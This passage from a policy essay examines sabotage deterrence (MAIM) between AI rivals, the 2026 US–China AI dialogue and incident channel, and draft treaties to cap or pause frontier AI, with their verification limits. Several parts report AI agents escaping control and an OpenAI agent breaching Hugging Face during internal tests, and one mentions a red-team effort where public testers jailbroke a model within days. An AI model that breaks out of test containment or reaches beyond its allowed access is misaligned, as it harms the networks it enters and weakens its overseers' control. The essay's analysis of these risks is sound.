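Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The threat of sabotage could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection, and the rival's response would reveal its intentions. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the threat would deter the rival. They still expect that few states would continue if they met a firm response.

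The threat also works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that neither superpower could escape retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should oppose level 5 security, the highest on RAND's scale, because it would keep rivals from seeing or disrupting the work.

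MAIM relies on rivals spying on each other's AI projects, which conflicts with protecting model weights. A spy with enough access to watch a project may also be able to copy its results, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want to keep weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. A heavily guarded national project of the kind Aschenbrenner wanted would make MAIM harder to sustain.

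#### Keeping the response limited

Supporters want states to begin with mild, deniable interference and escalate only if the rival continues. Each step would show how seriously a state took the danger and give its opponent time to negotiate. But the data centres that train AI may also serve banks, hospitals or the armed forces, so a limited attack could look like the start of a war. If mild measures only delay the project, the attacker will be tempted to threaten something more valuable, and MIRI considers that kind of deterrence much more dangerous.

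Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for superintelligence causes this danger and that MAIM would reduce it. Without agreed limits, they say, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to waiting for a rival's victory. They are right to compare MAIM with an unregulated race instead of with peace. But the comparison favours MAIM only if states use it to negotiate limits before a crisis. A government that threatened sabotage without negotiating would add to the danger.

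### How likely sabotage is to slow AI

Delaney has put rough numbers on MAIM as a prediction, assuming that the United States leads and China interferes:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China acts and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
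| All three | About 25% |

These estimates are one person's judgements, and the total would fall to 15 per cent if each were ten points lower or rise to 39 per cent if each were ten points higher. Delaney acknowledges that the claims also affect one another, because China is less likely to act if it expects fierce retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that the arrangement would be temporary, since better chips and methods will keep making dangerous projects easier. Even the 25 per cent figure therefore does not imply that the arrangement would last for years.

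Some RAND researchers would rely less on threats of attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less decisive. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it.

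Resilience of this kind would reduce the pressure to strike first, and a government can start on it without anyone else's agreement. It would offer much less protection against an AI system that had escaped everyone's control. Hardening the AI industry would also weaken the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends, so governments cannot simply combine the two plans. Delaney recommends research on verification under either strategy, because a government that later wanted a joint slowdown would need a way to check whether its rival was complying.

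## The United States–China dialogue of 2026

A government that fears sabotage could mistake a rival's AI accident for an attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The agreement does not require either country to slow or limit its AI development.

### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

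In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the White House, they also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but they set no specific rule for its other uses. The Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026:

| Date | What happened | Public evidence |
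|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI | Beijing's confirmation |
| September 23–25 | Xi visits Washington, and the two sides agree on the dialogue and the incident channel | Both governments' written accounts |
| November 10 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes what the dialogue will do | His speech |
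| November 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should take part in military decisions | Bessent's interview the next day |

Both governments worried in May that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). American officials proposed the notification arrangement shortly before the September summit, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (War on the Rocks, 2026).

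Bessent and He also handle the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* notes that the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond November 10, so it expires in January 2027.

### Where the two accounts of September differ

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They match closely, apart from a few words:

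| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The first difference may come from the translation of the Chinese text. The different names reflect a real but minor disagreement. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Because the Trump administration uses the term for all AI, the two texts cover the same incidents. A later administration that took the term literally could claim that the channel was only for systems far beyond human ability.

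The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting goes further than what the White House wrote about the dialogue. It includes a statement that AI "must be kept under human control" and a promise to jointly prevent its misuse. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

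It is also unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. Both texts mention a "next" exchange, perhaps because the governments counted the talks on AI that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported just before the summit as an earlier one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the phrase to mean the leaders' own meeting in November. Bessent said on November 10 that work had begun and the countries were still setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither government appears to have published an agenda, a list of participants or any results from a separate session in November.

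### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The understanding on military decisions has a weaker basis than the September agreement. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. That same day, however, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin joined a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

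Bessent also described the understanding in three ways during one CNBC interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

These rules would restrict very different weapons. A ship's gun that uses AI to shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor's approval breaks the first rule but probably not the others. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the attack satisfies the third rule but arguably breaks the second. Each military could keep almost any system it wanted by choosing the rule that allowed it.

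Both militaries have reasons to choose the loosest one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, and writing some would be a sensible first task for the dialogue.

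Trump's remarks don't make clear what he agreed to. He told reporters that there would be "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### What a warning channel can do

War on the Rocks classes the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their capabilities. Governments use such measures because even fierce rivals want to avoid a war that neither intended. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran. A government receiving such a report could use a direct channel to check it.

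The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to pass between them during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried typed text rather than speech, to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during a war in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. A warning that an escaped AI agent was not a deliberate attack would serve the same purpose.

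The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further because it set rules. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, and some had collided. The two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other, not simulate attacks by aiming weapons, and signal their intentions. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. Neither navy had to give up any ships. The agreement did not stop deliberate acts, and in 1988 Soviet vessels bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

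The AI channel resembles the hotline much more than the 1972 agreement. It has no published rules of conduct, such as a ban on testing attack agents on computers connected to the internet, and no regular review of complaints. Rules for AI would also be harder to apply, because both crews in a collision at sea know which ship hit them, while someone harmed by an AI agent may not know whose agent it was, or that it was an agent.

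Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods for containing AI agents during tests could make both countries safer with little risk. American officials did something similar in the early 1960s, when they publicly described the principle of electronic locks on nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to fit them too. Sharing the contents of cyber tests would be riskier, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains information on how to attack one.

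The September agreement contains no limits on AI, no verification and no penalties. A government could therefore attack a rival's network and use the channel to claim that an AI agent had escaped. An agreement to preserve and share activity records after each incident would make this lie harder to sustain.

The two countries tried something similar in 2015. They agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and set up a twice-yearly dialogue to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. That review is worth copying, but the meetings lapsed within a few years as relations worsened. A channel also fails if one side won't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023 after the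 United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officers also promised in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which could give the AI channel a second route when political leaders are not talking.

### The governments do not know enough

Johnson could explain where the American aircraft were going because the Navy had told him, but a government explaining an AI incident depends on what a private company has noticed and is willing to report. In an article for Delo, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin consider this the more urgent problem, since leading companies in both countries do not provide the information the channel would need.

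The July breach shows what could go wrong. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face on the same dates, Beijing might have called Washington on July 16, when the victim disclosed the attack. American officials could have honestly replied that they knew nothing about it, because OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19. They would then have had to call back and say that a company with a Pentagon contract was responsible, and Beijing would have had good reason to doubt both answers.

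For a warning to be useful, the company must notice the incident and tell its government, officials must understand the report and decide to share it, and the other government must believe them. If each of these five steps works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of incidents lead to a useful warning.

Both countries would therefore need to require frontier companies to report serious incidents to a named office. The duty should cover accidents during internal tests, which is how the Hugging Face breach began. The deadline should be very short when an agent may have reached a foreign network. The proposed FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, which is about as long as the whole July attack lasted. The office would need technical staff on duty at night and permission to call the other country without weeks of consultation.

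The American Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system, but Lee and Hedlin note that the Force is not a regulator. They want the White House to publish its testing framework and make it binding, or work with Congress on a law. For China, they suggest that the Cyberspace Administration set the reporting rules while technical bodies develop and approve the tests, and that Beijing consider creating a review group similar to the Force.

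Companies would also want to know what their government might pass on. A report that identifies the software flaw an agent exploited would help the other country's hackers as well as its defenders. The governments could agree on a short form that gives the time of the incident, the networks affected, how to recognise the agent's traffic and whether the developer has stopped the agent. This would usually be enough for the other side to start containing the damage, without revealing how the model works.

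Even good reporting would miss many incidents involving open-weight models, which Chinese companies often publish. As Lee and Hedlin point out, developers know much less about how people use a model once they have released its weights. If somebody in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it in an attack, the developer may learn about the attack from the news.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

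Trump expects the leader in AI to take nearly everything. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said after returning from Shenzhen. He believes the United States is well ahead and has said it is "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He would also reject regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value."

Bessent also made a defensive argument, saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American companies to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since American models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The second is partly right, because a better model helps defenders find flaws first, but a faster race leaves less time to fix them.

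China's leaders have been less explicit, so their reasons must partly be inferred. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. China would also lose more from a freeze because it is behind, and a freeze would preserve the American lead. American chip controls make this worse. The Commerce Department moved to restrict rented computing further on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus in China that more controls will only push its companies towards self-sufficiency.

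Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi's public remarks were more cautious. He said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control but did not propose a slower pace. If both governments think winning outweighs any danger they can see, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and better communication will not persuade either to hold back, though it can still prevent an accidental war while they race.

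### The wider forums

A series of international summits on AI has produced no binding limits. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in 2024, companies made voluntary safety commitments. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit of 2025. The Delhi summit of February 2026 gave more attention to economic development and access to AI.

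In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel cannot tell governments what to do. On September 23, 2026, the day Xi's visit to Washington began, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks. The council can impose binding measures, but either the United States or China can veto them.

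When China's foreign ministry welcomed the bilateral dialogue, it repeated that it wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China has also founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Given Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation", direct talks between Washington and Beijing are more likely than any of these bodies to produce a working arrangement soon.

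But people in other countries also bear the risk, and their governments are not part of a bilateral channel. Australia waited twelve weeks to learn from OpenAI about the intrusion into its Medicare portal, and nothing in the September agreement would have shortened that wait. The UN's Global Dialogue could help if governments used it to agree on a common definition of a serious incident and a list of offices to call in each country.

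## Draft treaties to cap or pause frontier AI

The dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 leaves both free to build whatever AI they like. Some researchers have drafted agreements that would set limits, so that governments have something to start from if a disaster or a near miss changes their minds.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a halt that could last for decades, to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and describe milder steps that could lead up to it.

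### A cap below today's models

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the training first |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training on a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |

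The cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. The treaty would let people keep using those models, because nobody can recall weights the public has downloaded, but it would bar developers from training them much further. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Earlier treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made its members scrap dozens of large warships.

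To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) into a declared facility. It would also give a new technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. Large data centres would stay where they were and admit inspectors. Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into somebody else's building and use them remotely.

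Sixteen chips running continuously would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach the cap, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could not easily break the main rule. Very few private individuals own that many chips.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. That would give those countries a reason to join, much as the trade restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention do.

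A cap on computation doesn't stop researchers from finding better ways to use it. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips.

The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Other countries could join the council later. This reflects who builds frontier AI, but it weakens the inspections. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Because approval needs consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, which no single country can do under the chemical weapons treaty. A refusal would at least alarm the other side, which would still gather its own intelligence and receive everything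 the technical body learned.

If one member suspects another of cheating, the suspected country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then require extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft lets a member sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in a country that never joined. Members would promise not to retaliate against a strike that is limited to preventing superintelligence, and the council would review the strike afterwards.

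This clause puts the threat of sabotage behind MAIM into a treaty, which would make parts of the threat work better. Attackers can more easily disable chips in known places, and inspections would give them better evidence. But it is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep its promise not to retaliate after a foreign air force had bombed its data centres. The clause is more credible against a smaller country. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

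### Stopping now or stopping later

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in 2026, would let AI become much more capable before stopping it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises the plan, which differs from the MIRI draft on almost every main point:

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Development stops | When the agreement takes effect | In 2035, after an agreement in 2029 |
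| Capability at that point | Whatever AI has reached by then | The level of top human experts |
| Length of the halt | Until it is safe to continue, possibly decades | Five years, with a restart in 2040 |
| Training during the halt | Allowed below the cap | Allowed only in audited data centres |
| Research | Partly forbidden | Open to the other side |

Plan A would give people several more years of progress and give governments time to build up inspections. Scher and colleagues object that waiting makes the inspectors' job harder. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must control what people do with it as well as prevent new training. A model as good as the top human experts could do forbidden research on the same chips that serve ordinary customers. By 2035 there would also be many more chips in many more places, and governments might have built secret data centres.

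That is a strong argument against waiting for expert-level AI, but it has already become somewhat weaker as an argument for stopping now. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since, as UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks show. Inspectors under either plan may therefore need to check what permitted models are working on.

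### What inspectors can check now

Drawing on nuclear verification, Baker stresses detecting breaches quickly and updating the rules as the technology changes. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. The methods that a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, turned out to be among the least developed. The table combines those ratings with the measures in the MIRI draft:

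| Layer | What works now | What governments still need |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Sales records, customs data and checks at a few factories | A worldwide register with identifiers that nobody can forge |
| Finding data centres | Spotting very large sites by their size, electricity use and heat | A reliable way to find sites with about 1,000 chips or fewer |
| Inspection | Visits and permanent inspectors | Enough inspectors, and rules for military sites |
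| Checking what chips are doing | Cloud companies' usage records, and software that recognises training if the operator cooperates | Meters that resist tampering, and proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection, asylum and confidential channels | A way to protect people inside secretive states |

Records work best for new chips, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. Taiwan's disputed status would make signing a treaty awkward, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar arrangement could allow AI inspections.

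Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Governments could order owners to report their chips and check the reports against sellers' records, though Megaspeed's purchases show that the buyer on record may not be the real user. Software could also check a chip's location by timing its response to a signal from a server at a known location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

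Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s would reach the cap in less than 12 days, so a country could break the main rule at a site that foreign satellites might miss. It could also test forbidden methods and build up a hidden stock of chips, though it would not get superintelligence that way, since dozens of existing models already exceed the cap. For sites this small, other countries would depend on that country's own police to search honestly.

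Inspection needs no new technology. American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Military and intelligence data centres are the main difficulty, because foreign inspectors could learn secrets there that have nothing to do with AI. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, which makes it easier for governments to sign but also gives a government that cheats an obvious place to hide a project.

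An inspector in a data centre can't tell what the machines are computing by looking at them. Software can recognise AI training from electricity use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are trying to fool it. Even if nobody tried to fool it, the software would raise many false alarms. If inspectors checked 1,000 computing jobs a day, two of them forbidden, and the software was wrong about one job in 20, it would probably catch both forbidden jobs but would also flag about 50 innocent ones.

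A cruder method is to connect the chips with cables that are fast enough to serve customers but too slow to train a large model. Better training methods could get around this limit. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections.

Chip makers could build more reliable checks into the hardware. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner might be able to alter them. Developers could also save copies of a model during training, so that inspectors could rerun a few segments of the training and confirm that the records were genuine. Ansari argues that such systems don't have to be unbreakable as long as any tampering leaves a trace, which is roughly the standard nuclear inspectors use.

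None of this is ready for a treaty. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, on-chip controls would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip makers started when Plan A's agreement took effect in 2029, they would finish between 2034 and 2037 and might miss the start of the pause. If they started in 2027, they should finish by 2035 even if development took the full four years. Until good checks exist, the MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

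Whistleblowers may be the best protection against a project that inspectors never find. Defectors, for example, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The draft would cancel contracts that forbid staff to report a breach, provide a confidential way to report it, and require members to offer informants and their families asylum. It does not offer informants money, because a government might see that as paying its citizens to betray it. A large secret training project needs many people, any of whom could talk, but a few researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers are much less likely to be caught.

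### Why the time to respond gets shorter

Even good inspectors need time to find a secret project, and the other country needs time to respond. Gan models how that time changes during a pause. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because at first 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

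During the pause, both countries keep installing chips to run their existing models. Gan again assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A project that starts in the second year has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but it has more chips, so the other country has less time to react even though it sees no change in the gap.

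To find out when cheating would end an agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts development and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If the probability of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which falls to the 2.5 from keeping the pause when *p* reaches about 32 per cent.

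If inspectors have half as long to reach that probability, they must search twice as intensively, which costs twice as much. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 |
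| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 |
| 18.9 | 6.89 months | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

From month 18.9, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, they could keep cooperating through month 31.8, the latest point the model covers. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheat no longer has time to catch up before the planned restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin.

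If the leader needed two months to restart its own work, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the follower made a verified promise to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation would last until month 25.5, because the pause would be safer and both sides would value it more. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

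Growing compute shortens the response time, so the most direct remedy is to slow that growth. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

The dates are much less certain than the direction of the change. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader. If growing compute shortens that time too, cooperation may end at month 12.4. A race is far more dangerous in the AI Futures Project's own scenario. With those risks, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating, so cooperation would be possible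 only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, which may be wrong. If the follower cheated and the leader waited out the whole 36 months, the follower would pull ahead, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists.

Deterrence is a low standard, because inspectors only have to make cheating unprofitable. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 6.7, more than four times its gain from cooperating. A government that feared extinction would want the stricter standard, though it would also value the pause much more.

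A successful pause could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a two-year joint pause lowers the chance from 80 per cent under a race to 7 per cent, assuming that the first country to finish can remove the danger from its rival's AI. Without that assumption, the pause lowers it from 99 per cent to 79 per cent.

Plan A's five-year pause would last more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. The two are not directly comparable because Plan A stops at a higher level of capability, but Plan A would still probably need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute than Gan assumes.

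### How a pause would end

Finke examined earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none specified the conditions under which it would no longer be needed. Their exit clauses mainly concerned countries that wanted to leave early. An AI agreement would also need to specify when its cap should end, because a permanent cap would eventually block systems that developers could build safely.

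A condition for raising the cap should reflect the danger, and every member should be able to tell when developers have met it, but these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to safety. A long period without AI accidents would be some evidence of safety, but only for the older models the agreement allowed, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its judgement.

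Safety tests can also give false comfort. Finke describes an AI system that well-rewarded testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

Finke recommends limiting AI first and settling the conditions for lifting the limits later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This may be the most that governments would sign, but a country that wanted to resume could reject every proposal. AI companies that expected this would spend the five years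 preparing for the restart.

If compute kept doubling every six months, developers would have about 1,000 times as much after five years, and removing the cap all at once could cause a very sudden jump in capability. Finke imagines raising the cap in gradual steps instead, which seems essential for any pause during which countries keep adding chips.

A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. Members that gave notice when construction began could resume training four months later, about when the data centre would be ready if it were built as quickly as the fastest so far.

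Four months' notice is short for a treaty. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites require longer, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. But even four months may be too long in this example, because the figure assumes that members detect the construction immediately. If they detected it two months late, the outsider would have a two-month head start. Longer notice would better protect against a member that wanted to leave for its own advantage, since the others would have more time to prepare or to persuade it to stay. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause at all.

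### Better methods and the policing of research

The most serious technical objection to a cap is that training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer who stayed within the cap could match a model that would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, above both the EU's and California's thresholds. Inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller clusters, because the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one within three years. Governments would soon be monitoring ordinary computers.

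This is why the draft restricts research, although Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in risky organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994 an international centre did the same with former Soviet weapons scientists, employing them on peaceful projects.

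A ban would probably slow progress considerably, because most researchers obey the law and want to publish their work, but it would be unlikely to stop progress completely. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary improvement, and it came from a team of eight, which is small enough to work in secret. In the United States, a ban on publishing AI methods would also face the same kind of free-speech challenge that Daniel Bernstein brought against the encryption rules.

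Governments could misuse these powers, especially those to track researchers and inspect what they compute. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who think it is far off would be accepting surveillance now to prevent something that may never happen. The draft would be easier to defend if independent courts supervised the domestic agencies that monitored researchers.

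### What a delay would cost

A halt would postpone the benefits of better AI as well as the dangers. The MIRI draft limits the loss of benefits by letting people keep using existing models and allowing specialised systems for medicine and other fields. But the more general systems it would halt might have cured diseases or made people much richer.

In a 2024 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled how much extinction risk such benefits would justify. He found that the answer depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, a chance of extinction as high as one in three is acceptable in his model in return for very fast growth. The acceptable risk is much smaller if extra income loses value quickly, unless AI also helps people live longer.

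Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman concluded in 2024 that society should gradually adopt a technology whose dangers become clearer over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology may even call for slower adoption.

Nick Bostrom makes a case against long delays in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without a major medical advance. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high risk is often worth taking. In many of the cases he considers, it is best to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

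The longer a halt lasts, the more it must reduce the chance of extinction to save lives on balance. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the 8 billion now alive. A rough calculation can assume that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is the assumption least favourable to delay. A one-year halt would then have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it allowed. A five-year halt would require a cut of 3.75 points, and a 30-year halt would require 22.5 points.

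Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Removing a risk of that size would make up for about 13 years of delay if AI could prevent all deaths, or about 130 years if it could prevent only a tenth of them. Counting future generations would justify an even longer halt. These figures assume that the halt works. If only the more careful countries observed it, the world would lose many of AI's benefits and still face much of the risk.
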